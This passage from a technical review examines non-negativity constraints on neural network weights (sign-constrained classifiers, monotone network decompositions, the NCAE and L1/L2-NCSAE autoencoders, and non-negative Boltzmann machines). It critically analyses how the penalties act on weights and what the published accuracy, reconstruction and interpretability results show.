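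But the resulting network would not be interpretable. For 10,000 digits it could need 9,999 hidden units, all with the same receptive field. If the input weights are nearly equal, each unit measures little more than the total ink in the image, and none detects a stroke. The theorem is only about what non-negative weights can represent. It doesn't guarantee that the network will classify new digits correctly or that training will find weights a person can interpret.

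The reconciliation extends from finite sets of points to continuous functions. The product of any two functions of the form $e^{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x}}$, where the entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are non-negative whole numbers, has the same form. By the Stone-Weierstrass theorem, sums of these functions with coefficients of either sign can therefore approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region. Each $e^{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x}}$ is an increasing function of a non-negative weighted sum of the inputs, and a sum of steep sigmoids can approximate it. The softmax shift then makes the output weights non-negative. A classifier with one non-negative hidden layer and a non-negative softmax layer can therefore approximate any continuous differences between its logits.

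Autoencoders get no such help, because they reconstruct each pixel separately. If all the weights are non-negative, brightening an input pixel can never darken a reconstructed pixel or make a hidden unit less active. But a good code sometimes requires a hidden unit to become less active. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the available parts are a dot on the left pixel and a bar across both. The dot alone is the best description when only the left pixel is lit, and the bar alone is best when both are, so the activity for the dot should drop from 1 to 0 as the right pixel lights up. NMF can make this change because it searches for the best code for each image, but an encoder with non-negative weights can't. This may be one reason why NMF reconstructed digits more accurately than the NNSAE in later comparisons.

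### Negative weights in the first layer only

In *Exploiting Layerwise Convexity of Rectifier Networks with Sign Constrained Weights*, An, Boussaid and colleagues (2017) studied ReLU networks with two hidden layers. They left the first layer's weights free and required all weights into the second hidden layer and the output to be zero or negative. They proved that such networks can separate any number of disjoint sets of patterns, with one output per class that is positive for its own patterns and negative for all others. Each output has to get the sign right by itself, so the result doesn't rely on a softmax to compare the classes.

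Two layers of non-positive weights behave much like two layers of non-negative ones. Raising a first-layer feature can only lower the activities in the second layer, and lower activities there can only raise the outputs. The outputs are therefore monotone in the first-layer features, and the network does all the subtraction it needs when it computes those features from the input. For XOR, even one hidden layer is enough:

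$$f = 0.5 - \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1) - \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2).$$

This is 0.5 when exactly one input is 1 and −0.5 otherwise. The second hidden unit has a weight of −1 from each input.

An and colleagues wanted networks that people could interpret geometrically. Their constraints make each output a concave function of the first-layer features, namely the minimum of several linear functions. They use this to divide each class into clusters. Each cluster fits inside a convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains no pattern from another class. The clusters can help people find outliers or see which features separate two groups. The constraints don't help with receptive fields, because the first layer, which one would draw as images, keeps both positive and negative weights.

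### Splitting a network into two monotone ones

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, start from an ordinary trained ReLU network and rewrite it as the difference of two monotone networks, $f = g - h$. The method relies on the identity

$$\text{ReLU}(a - b) = \max(a, b) - b.$$

They first split each weight matrix into $\mathbf{W} = \mathbf{W}^+ - \mathbf{W}^-$, where both parts are non-negative. Every layer then carries two streams of activities, which they compute from the previous layer's streams $\mathbf{a}^+$ and $\mathbf{a}^-$:

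$$\mathbf{z}^+ = \mathbf{W}^+\mathbf{a}^+ + \mathbf{W}^-\mathbf{a}^-, \qquad \mathbf{z}^- = \mathbf{W}^-\mathbf{a}^+ + \mathbf{W}^+\mathbf{a}^-.$$

The new positive stream is $\max(\mathbf{z}^+, \mathbf{z}^-)$, and the new negative stream is $\mathbf{z}^-$. Their difference equals the original activity, so the network's predictions don't change.

A ReLU unit with weights of 8, −8 and 1, like those in the first example of cancellation, has streams of 7.7 and 7.2 for inputs of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. For inputs of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the streams are 1.3 and 0.8. The difference is 0.5 both times, but the streams show how much cancelled to produce it. The decomposition only postpones the subtraction to the end of the network.

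In deep networks the streams become very large because nothing reduces them. When VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, was split without any correction, activities in the late layers reached the order of $10^{18}$, with rounding errors of around $10^9$. Zimmermann and Loho, who ran this test, had to rescale or shift both streams repeatedly to keep the calculation usable.

They then used the streams to draw heat maps of the pixels behind a prediction. On VGG16, the brightest point of their best map lay on the object in 93.8% of test images, compared with 88.7% for the best existing method they tested. On ResNet18, another image classifier, the results were nearly equal, at 97.2% and 97.1%. One of their methods, SplitLRP, failed a basic check. When they replaced the weights of VGG16's last three layers with random numbers, the ranking of the pixels hardly changed, with a correlation of at least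 0.999 between the old and new rankings, so its maps can't be used to explain what those layers contribute. Zimmermann and Loho attribute the failure to the explosive growth that non-negative weights cause.

### What the constraint costs in accuracy

Zimmermann and Loho also trained constrained networks from scratch on MNIST. One design had three fully connected hidden layers of 800 units each, and the other was convolutional, applying small sets of weights at every position in the image. Both used maxout units, which take the larger of two weighted sums. The table gives the median test accuracy over ten runs, in percent.

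| Network | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 98.39 | 99.19 |
| Non-negative weights after the first layer | 98.36 | 99.16 |
| All weights non-negative | 98.30 | 98.50 |
| Difference of two networks with all weights non-negative | 98.55 | 98.06 |
| Difference of two unconstrained networks | 98.47 | 97.94 |

In the fully connected design, requiring non-negative weights raised the error rate by 0.09 percentage points, much less than the variation between runs. A network with monotone outputs can evidently distinguish a 3 from an 8 when it only has to rank the classes. In the convolutional design, the constraint nearly doubled the error rate, from 0.81% to 1.50%. Allowing negative weights only in the first layer eliminated almost all of this increase, which fits An and colleagues' result that a network can do its subtraction in that layer.

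The difference of two monotone networks did best among the fully connected designs in the table. Part of its advantage over a single network probably comes from having two networks, since a pair of unconstrained ones also did better than a single one. Among the convolutional designs, both pairs did worse than the single networks, so the constraint is unlikely to be the cause of the worse results.

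The pairs did help somewhat with interpretation. In one convolutional pair, with non-negative weights after the first layer, the second network received the inverted image, $1 - \mathbf{x}$, so it responded to missing ink. When Zimmermann and Loho showed it a 3, this network was sensitive to the gaps between the arches for the classes 6, 8 and 9, while the first network responded to the strokes that were present. Inverting the input rewrites a negative weight as a positive one, because $-wx = w(1-x) - w$, but the new form makes it easier to see that the unit responds to an empty pixel.

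In other experiments, requiring non-negative weights hurt performance only slightly or not at all. In *Non-negative connectivity causes bow-tie architecture in neural circuits* (2025), a classifier without the constraint reached 99.64% accuracy on test data, slightly higher than the same network with the constraint, and learned slightly faster. The constraint also left many input and hidden units inactive, so the network narrowed in the middle. *Deep in the Bowel* (2020) describes a sparse network that predicts the chemicals in the gut from the microbes there. Setting negative weights to zero after every training step improved the network's fit and left it with fewer connections. *Deep in the Bowel* attributes the extra sparsity to units competing for influence when none can have a negative weight.

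The way the constraint is enforced also affects sparsity. *MonoNet* replaces each weight $w$ with $e^w$, which is always positive, so no connection disappears completely. Zimmermann and Loho tried the exponential, the square and a smooth version of the ReLU, but got the best accuracy by passing the weights through the ReLU itself, which can set them to exactly zero. They also applied the ReLU to the biases. Chorowski's theorem needs negative biases, but their networks used batch normalisation, which has the same effect because it subtracts a unit's average input before the activation function.

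## An L2 penalty on negative weights: the 2016 autoencoder

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues took up the questions about classification and stacked networks that Lemme and colleagues had left open. They introduced the nonnegativity-constrained autoencoder (NCAE). Unlike the NNSAE, it has separate weights for encoding and decoding, and its output has a sigmoid and biases. Its training loss is

$$J_{NCAE} = J_E + \beta J_{KL} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum f(w), \qquad f(w) = \begin{cases} w^2 & \text{if } w < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

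Here $J_E$ is the reconstruction error, and $J_{KL}$ keeps each hidden unit's average activity near the target $p$. The sum covers every weight in both layers but no biases.

The main baseline was an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE), which has symmetric weight decay in place of the one-sided penalty. Both networks used $p = 0.05$, $\beta = 3$ and a penalty strength of 0.003, so the two losses penalize negative weights equally and differ only in that the NCAE loss does not penalize positive weights.

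### Where a negative weight settles

Suppose the rest of the loss pulls a weight down with force $g$, meaning that its slope with respect to the weight is $g$. The penalty pushes a negative weight up with force $\alpha|w|$. The weight stops moving when the two forces are equal, which happens at

$$w = -\frac{g}{\alpha}.$$

For $g = 0.0003$ and $\alpha = 0.003$, the weight settles at −0.1. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.03 moves it to −0.01, and raising it to 0.3 moves it to −0.001. No finite $\alpha$ brings the weight to zero, because the penalty's gradient shrinks as the weight approaches zero. In a real network $g$ changes as the weight moves, but the equation still holds wherever the weight settles.

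All quadratic penalties behave like this. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of Nocedal and Wright's textbook on numerical optimisation, proves that the remaining violation of a constraint is roughly inversely proportional to the penalty strength. The standard method therefore raises the strength in steps, starting each round from the previous solution. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues instead kept $\alpha$ fixed throughout training. They could not simply have fixed it at a huge value, because strong quadratic penalties make the problem badly scaled. According to the chapter, quasi-Newton algorithms perform poorly on such problems, and they used one of these, L-BFGS.

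For a decoder weight, one can calculate how far below zero the penalty lets it settle. The downward pull on the weight between hidden unit $j$ and pixel $i$ is the average over all images of

$$(\hat{x}_i - x_i)\,\hat{x}_i(1-\hat{x}_i)\,h_j.$$

The factor that multiplies $h_j$ is at most 4/27, or about 0.148. If the unit's average activity is 0.05, the pull is at most 0.0074. The weight could then settle as low as −2.5 with $\alpha = 0.003$, which barely limits it, but no lower than −0.025 with $\alpha = 0.3$.

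Ayinde and Zurada found many small negative weights when they examined trained NCAEs. In a network trained on NORB, a collection of toy photographs, the weights lay almost evenly on both sides of zero. They too attribute this to the L2 penalty pushing only weakly on weights near zero.

### Training the layers one at a time

To build a classifier for MNIST, Hosseini-Asl and colleagues first trained an NCAE with 200 hidden units on the images. They then trained a second NCAE, with 20 hidden units, on the activities of those 200. Next they trained a softmax layer to predict the digit from the 20 activities, adding the same one-sided penalty on the softmax weights to the classification loss $J_{CL}$. Finally they stacked the two encoders and the softmax layer and fine-tuned the whole network with the loss

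$$J_{DN} = J_{CL} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{\text{softmax}} f(w).$$

During fine-tuning, the penalty thus applies only to the softmax layer, where non-negativity doesn't rule out any classifier. An L2 penalty generally leaves some weights below zero, but none remain negative in this layer once training has fully converged. As long as a unit has a negative softmax weight, raising all of its softmax weights by the same amount lowers the penalty without changing the classification loss.

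In the hidden layers, where negative weights can cancel positive ones, nothing stops weights from becoming negative again. After fine-tuning, 5.76% of the first layer's weights were negative, or about 9,000 out of 156,800. This is surprisingly few given the nearly even split that Ayinde and Zurada saw on NORB, unless the count leaves out weights just below zero. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues also drew the receptive fields of a network that kept the penalty on every layer during fine-tuning. But the accuracies they report come from networks with unpenalised hidden layers, so we can't tell from them how accurate a fully constrained network would be.

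### Reconstructing digits and faces

In the experiments on single autoencoders, the SAE's receptive fields on MNIST included blurred digits and large pieces of digits, while the NCAE's looked like strokes and dots. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues describe the NCAE's fields as more localised than those of the NNSAE and NMF, but a few sentences later they call the NNSAE's and NMF's features "more local than NCAE" and therefore harder to recognise as strokes. The second description matches Ponchon and colleagues' criticism that the NNSAE's shapes are too local. If that description is right, the NCAE's advantage is that its features are larger and easier to recognise.

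The NCAE also had the lowest reconstruction errors on test images. The table gives half the squared error, summed over the pixels of an image and averaged over images.

| Method | MNIST digits, 196 hidden units | ORL faces, 300 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 7.50 | 8.64 |
| NNSAE | 4.38 | 15.74 |
| NMF | 2.81 | 7.57 |
| NCAE | 1.88 | 5.49 |

For MNIST, these figures correspond to a mean squared error per pixel of 0.0191 for the SAE and 0.0048 for the NCAE. The NCAE's lead over NMF on MNIST was not consistent. When Hosseini-Asl and colleagues varied the number of hidden units, the two methods had similar errors, and the NCAE was better in only one case.

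Hosseini-Asl and colleagues attribute the accurate reconstructions to the parts that non-negativity makes the network learn. But the comparison with the SAE can't establish this, because both networks have the same penalty on negative weights. The NCAE omits the SAE's penalty on positive weights, so its loss is never higher for the same weights. Its errors should be lower because training no longer has to keep positive weights small. The omitted penalty can be large. An autoencoder with 784 inputs and 196 hidden units has 307,328 weights, and if their typical size is 0.1, symmetric decay adds about 4.6 to the loss, more than twice the NCAE's reconstruction error.

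The baselines don't include an autoencoder without any weight penalty. On the training set, its lowest possible value of $J_E + \beta J_{KL}$ can't be higher than the NCAE's, because it can use any weights that the NCAE can. Lemme and colleagues included such a baseline for the NNSAE and found that the penalty made reconstruction worse.

Qin, Shang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Deep Part-based Representation by Preserving Data Distribution*, found a much smaller gap on MNIST. With 500 hidden units, the NCAE's error was 3.05 and the SAE's was 3.53, a difference of 14%, compared with 75% in 2016. The settings were nominally the same, but their loss omits the factor of ½ in the reconstruction term, which halves the relative strength of the weight penalties. Weaker penalties would narrow the gap if decay on positive weights had caused much of the SAE's error in 2016, though the larger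 hidden layer may also have helped.

Qin and colleagues also tested whether the codes help an algorithm sort data into groups without labels. They used a deep autoencoder to reduce each item to a code of ten numbers, then grouped the codes with k-means, a standard clustering method. The NCAE's codes gave higher accuracy than the SAE's on all five data sets, by between 1.2 and 7.5 percentage points. On MNIST, accuracy was 65.6% with the NCAE and 60.9% with the SAE. But on two of the image collections, clustering the raw pixels worked better than clustering the NCAE's codes.

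### Topics in newswire stories

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues also trained an NCAE with 15 hidden units on Reuters newswire stories from 1987. They represented each story as a list of numbers, one for each of 200 words, with higher values for words that are frequent in the story but rare elsewhere. To interpret a hidden unit, they listed the 20 words with the largest weights to it.

Some of the lists have an obvious topic. One contains "grain", "wheat", "crop", "corn" and "rice", while another starts with "oil" and "barrel" and includes "opec". Others are harder to interpret. The list labelled as company acquisitions includes stems of "acquire" and "merger", but also "barrel" and a stem of "barley".

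They selected seven of the 15 units to display, and gave no matching lists for the SAE. They had also chosen the 200 words that carried the most information about a story's topic label. Words that indicate the same topic tend to occur together, so an autoencoder with weights of either sign might group them too. The lists are still easier to use when the weights are mostly non-negative, because a list of the largest positive weights then omits less of what affects the unit.

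### Does a soft constraint give better parts?

The ORL collection contains ten photographs of each of 40 people. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues reduced the photographs to 46 × 56 pixels and trained each method with 100 hidden units or basis images. NMF and the NNSAE produced mostly whole faces, as NMF had for Hoyer. Most of the NCAE's receptive fields showed several facial features together, such as an eye, a nose and a mouth.

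Hosseini-Asl and colleagues concluded that the NCAE can learn parts because its constraint is soft, while the hard constraints in NMF and the NNSAE force those methods to learn complex basis images.

Their own test of the penalty strength suggests that the softness of the constraint was not responsible for the parts. If it were, a harder constraint should have made the parts less clear. They trained the NCAE on the faces with three values of $\alpha$ from 0.003 to 0.3, and the receptive fields became sparser and covered smaller parts of the face as $\alpha$ rose. The clearest parts came from the network with $\alpha = 0.3$, whose decoder weights could hardly be negative.

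Hoyer showed that adding a hard sparseness constraint to NMF can also produce parts from the same photographs. *Sparse NMF with Archetypal Regularization* (2021) describes a similar result with 25 basis images. When these were limited to an average of 4,000 non-zero pixels out of 10,304, some showed foreheads, cheeks or eyes, but others remained whole faces. Plain NMF therefore seems to fail to find parts in these faces because nothing makes its basis images sparse enough.

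The NCAE has another advantage unrelated to softness. Its output biases can store an average face, so the hidden units only need to add what distinguishes one face from another. NMF and the NNSAE have no output biases and must build the average face from their basis images, which favours images of whole faces. This may also be why the NNSAE's reconstruction error on ORL was almost three times the NCAE's. Testing softness by itself would require training the NCAE twice, once with the penalty and once with every negative weight set to zero after each step.

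### Classification before and after fine-tuning

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues compared classifiers built from different autoencoders. The denoising autoencoder learns to restore inputs that have half their entries blanked out, and the dropout autoencoder trains with a random half of its hidden units switched off. The networks for MNIST and NORB had hidden layers of 200 and 20 units, and the network for Reuters had a single layer of 15. Each cell gives the test accuracy in percent before and after fine-tuning, averaged over ten runs.

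| Autoencoder | MNIST | NORB | Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCAE | 84.83 → 97.91 | 75.54 → 87.76 | 57.18 → 81.15 |
| SAE | 52.81 → 97.29 | 20.00 → 87.26 | 39.00 → 78.60 |
| NNSAE | 69.72 → 97.18 | 19.93 → 79.00 | – |
| Denoising | 11.26 → 97.11 | 44.03 → 88.11 | 39.00 → 76.35 |
| Dropout | 16.77 → 96.73 | 49.49 → 87.75 | 39.00 → 72.12 |

Before fine-tuning, the NCAE led by a wide margin, but several of the autoencoders it was compared with were not working. NORB has five categories of equal size, so guessing would score about 20%, and the SAE and the NNSAE did no better than that. On Reuters, three autoencoders scored exactly 39.00%, which suggests that each classifier gave every story the same label.

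Weight decay may explain the SAE's failures on the image data. Its second autoencoder has to reproduce activities that average only about 0.05, so better reconstruction can reduce the loss only slightly. The decay penalty on every weight can then outweigh this gain and shrink the weights until the hidden units barely respond to the input. The NCAE avoids this problem because its positive weights don't decay. The SAE's results also vary across papers. Ayinde and Zurada later reported 73.5% for an almost identical network on MNIST.

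Fine-tuning removes most of the NCAE's lead. On MNIST, its advantage over the SAE falls from 32 percentage points to 0.62, though its error rate is still lower, at 2.09% against 2.71%. On Reuters it stays 2.55 points ahead of the SAE. On NORB it stays half a point ahead of the SAE but loses its lead over the denoising autoencoder, which scores slightly higher, and the dropout autoencoder, which scores almost the same. Neither of these last two differences is statistically significant.

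Even these smaller leads may be partly due to the 400-iteration limit on fine-tuning. The rival networks all reached it, so some of them might have improved with more iterations. The NCAE network needed only 97 iterations on MNIST and 242 on NORB. The penalty also sped up fine-tuning for the denoising autoencoder. When Hosseini-Asl and colleagues added it, fine-tuning took 106 iterations, and accuracy on MNIST before fine-tuning rose from 11.26% to 84.37%. The final accuracy rose only from 97.11% to 97.42%.

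### The same penalty in a Boltzmann machine

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues were not the first to put a one-sided L2 penalty on a network's weights. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Parts-based Representations with Nonnegative Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, had already used non-negativity to find parts of digits and faces and themes in documents. A restricted Boltzmann machine has visible units, which hold the data, and hidden units. It assigns a probability to every combination of their on and off states, and training raises the probability of the data. Given the visible states $v_n$, hidden unit $k$ switches on with probability

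$$\sigma\Big(b_k + \sum_n w_{nk}v_n\Big),$$

the same formula as for an autoencoder's encoder. The machine uses the same weights in the other direction to generate data from the hidden states.

*Nonnegative Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Parts-based Representations Discovery and Predictive Model Stabilization* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2017) gives the details for restricted Boltzmann machines. Training lowers a weight when its two units are on together more often in the machine's samples than in the data. If they are on together 6% of the time in the samples and 5% in the data, the downward pull is 0.01. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight would settle at −0.1, by the same rule as in the NCAE.

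On the ORL faces, raising $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.1 gradually changed the receptive fields from whole faces to parts, which is further evidence that a stronger constraint gives better parts. Nguyen and colleagues also initialized the visible biases so that the machine reproduced the average image without any hidden units. This fits the idea that biases free the hidden units to learn parts.

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 turns their model into an ordinary Boltzmann machine, so comparing the two isolates the effect of penalising negative weights. Nguyen and colleagues report that the constraint makes the model somewhat worse at reconstructing the data, as in the NNSAE. The penalty hardly affected classification. They trained both machines on MNIST with 500 hidden units and passed the codes to a support vector machine, a standard classifier. The test error was 1.40% with the penalty, 1.38% without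 it, and 3.25% with NMF's codes. When they increased the number of hidden units, the number in use levelled off at about 150 with the penalty, while the ordinary machine used all of them.

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) applied the method to electronic medical records in *Learning vector representation of medical objects via EMR-driven nonnegative restricted Boltzmann machines*. In 2017 the group used the records of 1,405 heart-failure patients in Victoria, Australia, to predict who would return to hospital within six months. Clinicians want to know which risk factors such a prediction depends on. The usual tool for finding them is the lasso, a linear model with a symmetric L1 penalty that sets most weights to zero. But if two risk factors are highly correlated, the lasso tends to keep one more or less at random, so its list of factors can change when the data change slightly.

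Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained the non-negative machine with 200 hidden units and ran the lasso on its hidden activities. To get back to the original risk factors, they combined the two sets of weights:

$$\bar{w}_n = \sum_k \hat{w}_k\,w_{nk},$$

where $\hat{w}_k$ is the lasso's weight for hidden unit $k$. This formula treats the hidden units as linear and ignores their sigmoids, so it only approximates how the model uses each factor. Cancellation can also return at this step. The lasso's weights can have either sign, so a factor that feeds two hidden units with opposite lasso weights may end up with a combined weight near zero even if both units affect the prediction.

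To measure stability, they repeated the training on ten random resamplings of the patients and compared the lists of top factors. One of their measures, the Jaccard index, divides the number of factors that two lists share by the number that appear in either. Two lists of 100 factors that share 50 score 50/150, or 0.33. The lists from the non-negative machine were much more stable than those from the lasso alone, and the ordinary Boltzmann machine gave the least stable lists. The two Boltzmann machines differ only in the penalty, so non-negativity probably explains the difference in stability between them. NMF followed by the lasso gave more stable short lists than the non-negative machine, but the machine's lists were as stable at about 150 factors.

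The predictions were weak with every method. Nguyen and colleagues measured them by the AUC, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who returned than for a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Lasso alone | 0.621 |
| Non-negative Boltzmann machine and lasso | 0.608 |
| Ordinary Boltzmann machine and lasso | 0.600 |
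| NMF and lasso | 0.569 |

With only 317 patients in the test set, the confidence intervals overlap widely, running from 0.564 to 0.678 for the lasso alone and from 0.551 to 0.666 for the non-negative machine. It is therefore unclear from these data whether the more stable lists came with lower accuracy.

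## A combined L1 and L2 penalty: the 2018 autoencoder

Ayinde and Zurada designed their 2018 autoencoder to remove the small negative weights that remain in the NCAE. Each of these weights has little effect, but hundreds together can change a hidden unit's output considerably. MNIST pixels have a mean of about 0.13, so the pixel values of an average digit add up to about 100. If a hidden unit has a weight of −0.01 to every pixel, those weights lower the unit's total input by about 1, which can reduce its output from 0.5 to 0.27. Someone who looked only at the unit's large weights would miss the cause of this drop.

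The remedy is to add an L1 penalty on negative weights to the L2 penalty that the NCAE already has. Ayinde, Hosseini-Asl and Zurada (2016) first tried this in *Visualizing and Understanding Nonnegativity Constrained Sparse Autoencoder in Deep Learning*, a conference paper that reports a more understandable network and a very small loss of accuracy. Ayinde and Zurada call their 2018 version the L1/L2-NCSAE. Its training loss is

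$$J = J_{AE} + \beta J_{KL} + \sum f(w), \qquad f(w) = \begin{cases} \alpha_1\,\Gamma(w) + \frac{\alpha_2}{2}w^2 & \text{if } w < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $J_{AE}$ is the reconstruction error and $J_{KL}$ is the activation sparsity term. The sum covers the weights of both layers but not the biases. $\Gamma(w)$ is a smoothed version of the absolute value $|w|$. Setting $\alpha_1$ to 0 turns the L1/L2-NCSAE back into the NCAE.

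### What a true L1 term would do

Before looking at the smoothing, suppose that $\Gamma(w)$ is simply $|w|$, and that the rest of the loss pulls a weight down with a fixed force $g$. While the weight is positive, the penalty doesn't act on it, so it falls to zero. If it went below zero, the L2 term would push it up with force $\alpha_2|w|$ and the L1 term with force $\alpha_1$, however small the weight. The weight therefore settles at

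$$w = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } 0 < g \leq \alpha_1 \\ -\dfrac{g - \alpha_1}{\alpha_2} & \text{if } g > \alpha_1. \end{cases}$$

The L1 term holds weakly pulled weights at exactly zero, and the L2 term limits how far below zero the others can go. With the L2 term alone, every weight with a downward pull $g$ would settle below zero, at $-g/\alpha_2$. If only the L1 term were used, a weight whose pull exceeds $\alpha_1$ would keep falling until the pull weakened, because the upward force from the penalty is constant.

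Even a true one-sided L1 term produces fewer zeros than a symmetric one. In the earlier example of a weight with loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-a)^2$ and a penalty strength of 0.1, the symmetric L1 penalty moves the weight to zero for both $a = 0.05$ and $a = -0.05$. The one-sided penalty does so only for $a = -0.05$ and leaves the weight at 0.05 when $a = 0.05$. A reader would still have to interpret all the small positive weights.

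### Smoothing the corner

The graph of $|w|$ has a corner at zero, where it has no derivative. Ayinde and Zurada wanted to avoid numerical instability there, so they replaced the corner with a piece of a parabola:

$$\Gamma(w) = \begin{cases} |w| & \text{if } |w| > \kappa \\ \dfrac{w^2}{2\kappa} + \dfrac{\kappa}{2} & \text{if } |w| \leq \kappa. \end{cases}$$

They list this smoothing among the additions to the 2016 conference paper. The parabola replaces $|w|$ within a distance $\kappa$ of zero and meets it with the same height and slope, so the curve has no kink at the join. In an overview of constrained autoencoders, Ayinde and Zurada plot the curve for $\kappa$ from 0.4 to 1.5, and it gets visibly rounder as $\kappa$ grows. They used $\kappa = 0.1$ in the 2018 experiments.

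On the parabola, the slope of $\Gamma$ is $w/\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.1$, a weight of −0.1 gets the full L1 push, but one of −0.05 gets half of it and one of −0.01 gets a tenth. The push fades as the weight approaches zero, as the L2 penalty's does, so the smoothing removes the property for which Ayinde and Zurada added the L1 term.

### The published settings

Ayinde and Zurada set $\alpha_1$ to 0.0003 and $\alpha_2$ to 0.003, with the same $\beta = 3$ and $p = 0.05$ as in the 2016 NCAE. They chose these values by testing on 9,000 images held out from the training set, then retrained the network on the whole set. For a weight between −0.1 and 0, the upward force is

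$$\frac{\alpha_1}{\kappa}|w| + \alpha_2|w| = 0.003\,|w| + 0.003\,|w| = 0.006\,|w|.$$

In this range, the combined penalty is an L2 penalty of twice the strength. Below −0.1, the L1 term adds a constant force of 0.0003, which matters less as weights become more negative. At a weight of −1, it is a tenth of the L2 term's force.

The table compares where a weight comes to rest under the three penalties, for $\alpha_1 = 0.0003$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.003$.

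| Downward pull $g$ | L2 alone | L1 and L2 as published | True L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −0.033 | −0.017 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.0006 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.0012 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

These values come from the formulas with the pull held fixed, whereas in training the pull on each weight changes as the others move. They still show that the published penalty differs from a true L1 penalty in its effect on small weights, which it halves but doesn't bring to zero.

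If the loss's pull on each weight is held fixed, the published penalty leaves the same weights negative as L2 alone. Under either penalty, a weight ends up below zero whenever the loss pulls it down at zero, however weakly. Ayinde (2019), in the doctoral dissertation *Receptive fields optimization in deep learning for enhanced interpretability*, writes that the L1 term forces most of the small negative weights to become zero. The formulas support this for a true L1 term, but not for the smoothed one. The overview describes the effect more cautiously, as a reduction in the number and size of the negative weights.

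Ayinde and Zurada illustrate the penalty with graphs in which $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are 1 or 0. They observe that the two terms together act more strongly than either alone, as any two penalties that push in the same direction would. The graphs also give the L1 term a much larger role than it has in the experiments. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are both 1 and $\kappa$ is 0.1, the L1 term pushes ten times as hard as the L2 term near zero, whereas the two push equally hard with the published settings.

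A smaller $\kappa$ would have come closer to a true L1 term. With $\kappa = 0.001$, a pull of 0.0003 would leave the weight at about −0.001. But an L2 penalty with a strength of 0.3 would leave it at the same value, and Hosseini-Asl and colleagues had already trained the NCAE on faces at that strength. Both choices also make the optimization problem badly scaled for L-BFGS, as strong quadratic penalties do.

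One could instead get exact zeros by handling the L1 term outside the gradient. After each gradient step with learning rate $\eta$, one would add $\eta\alpha_1$ to every negative weight, stopping at zero. This is a one-sided version of soft thresholding, a standard method for L1 penalties. It resembles the NNSAE's decay, which also acts after the error correction.

Ayinde and Zurada also drop the factor of ½ from the reconstruction error, which makes the penalties relatively weaker. Taken literally, their combined penalty on weights between −0.1 and 0 is therefore exactly as strong, relative to the reconstruction error, as the NCAE's L2 penalty was in 2016. This doesn't affect comparisons within the 2018 paper if its NCAE used the same reconstruction term.

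### A step at zero

The smoothing formula creates a step in the penalty at zero, a side effect that Ayinde and Zurada don't discuss. The parabola's lowest value is $\kappa/2$, or 0.05, so a weight just below zero adds $0.0003 \times 0.05 = 0.000015$ to the loss, while a weight of exactly zero adds nothing. The Huber function, the usual form of this curve in statistics, avoids the step by subtracting $\kappa/2$ everywhere.

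The gradient doesn't reflect the step, so gradient descent can leave a weight at a value where the loss isn't lowest. For a pull of 0.0003, the total loss is slightly lower at a weight of 0 than at −0.05, but the slope at −0.05 is zero, so a weight there doesn't move.

L-BFGS, however, also compares total losses to set the length of each step. If the code implemented the formula as written, a step that made 1,000 more weights negative would add 0.015 to the loss, which might lead the algorithm to shorten the step. This could reduce the number of negative weights by accident.

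### Positive weights and sparsity

The 2018 paper says that under the combined penalty "large positive connections are preserved while their magnitudes are shrunk". But $f(w)$ is zero for every positive weight, so nothing in the loss would shrink them. In the dissertation, Ayinde rewrote the sentence to refer only to negative weights.

The trained networks show no sign of shrinking either. Ayinde gives the mean weights of two autoencoders trained on NORB:

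| Layer | NCAE | L1/L2-NCSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | −0.0026 | 0.0017 |
| Decoder | 0.0826 | 0.1573 |

The decoder's mean nearly doubled with the L1 term. These figures don't show whether negative weights moved up or positive weights grew, since either would raise the mean. But they do show that the even split around zero that Ayinde and Zurada describe for the NCAE fits its encoder better than its decoder.

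The penalty makes weights sparse partly by stopping them near zero as they decrease. When the loss pushes a positive weight below zero, the penalty begins to resist further decrease. Many weights that could otherwise have become large and negative therefore gather just below zero.

With less cancellation from negative weights, positive weights also shrink, as in the NNSAE. The activation sparsity term can also shrink positive weights in the encoder. A positive weight raises a unit's average activity, and when that activity is above the target of 0.05, the term reduces the weight, although training can also reduce the activity by lowering the bias.

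These effects depend on the data and don't reach every weight. Some pixels at the edge of MNIST images are black in every training image. An encoder weight from such a pixel never affects the unit's activity, so neither the reconstruction error nor the activation sparsity term changes it. The penalty moves the weight towards zero if it starts out negative, but a positive weight keeps its random starting value. Ordinary weight decay would shrink both, so for these weights the one-sided penalty gives less sparsity than the symmetric one.

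### What the weights looked like

Ayinde and Zurada compared the L1/L2-NCSAE with the NCAE, the SAE and a dropout autoencoder, each with 196 hidden units and trained on MNIST. The SAE's receptive fields showed large or blurred pieces of digits, and the dropout autoencoder's were fuzzy. The L1/L2-NCSAE's receptive fields showed small strokes and dots, which Ayinde and Zurada judged sparser and more localised than the NCAE's. Histograms showed that the NCAE had fewer and smaller negative weights than the SAE, and that the L1/L2-NCSAE had fewer and smaller negative weights than the NCAE.

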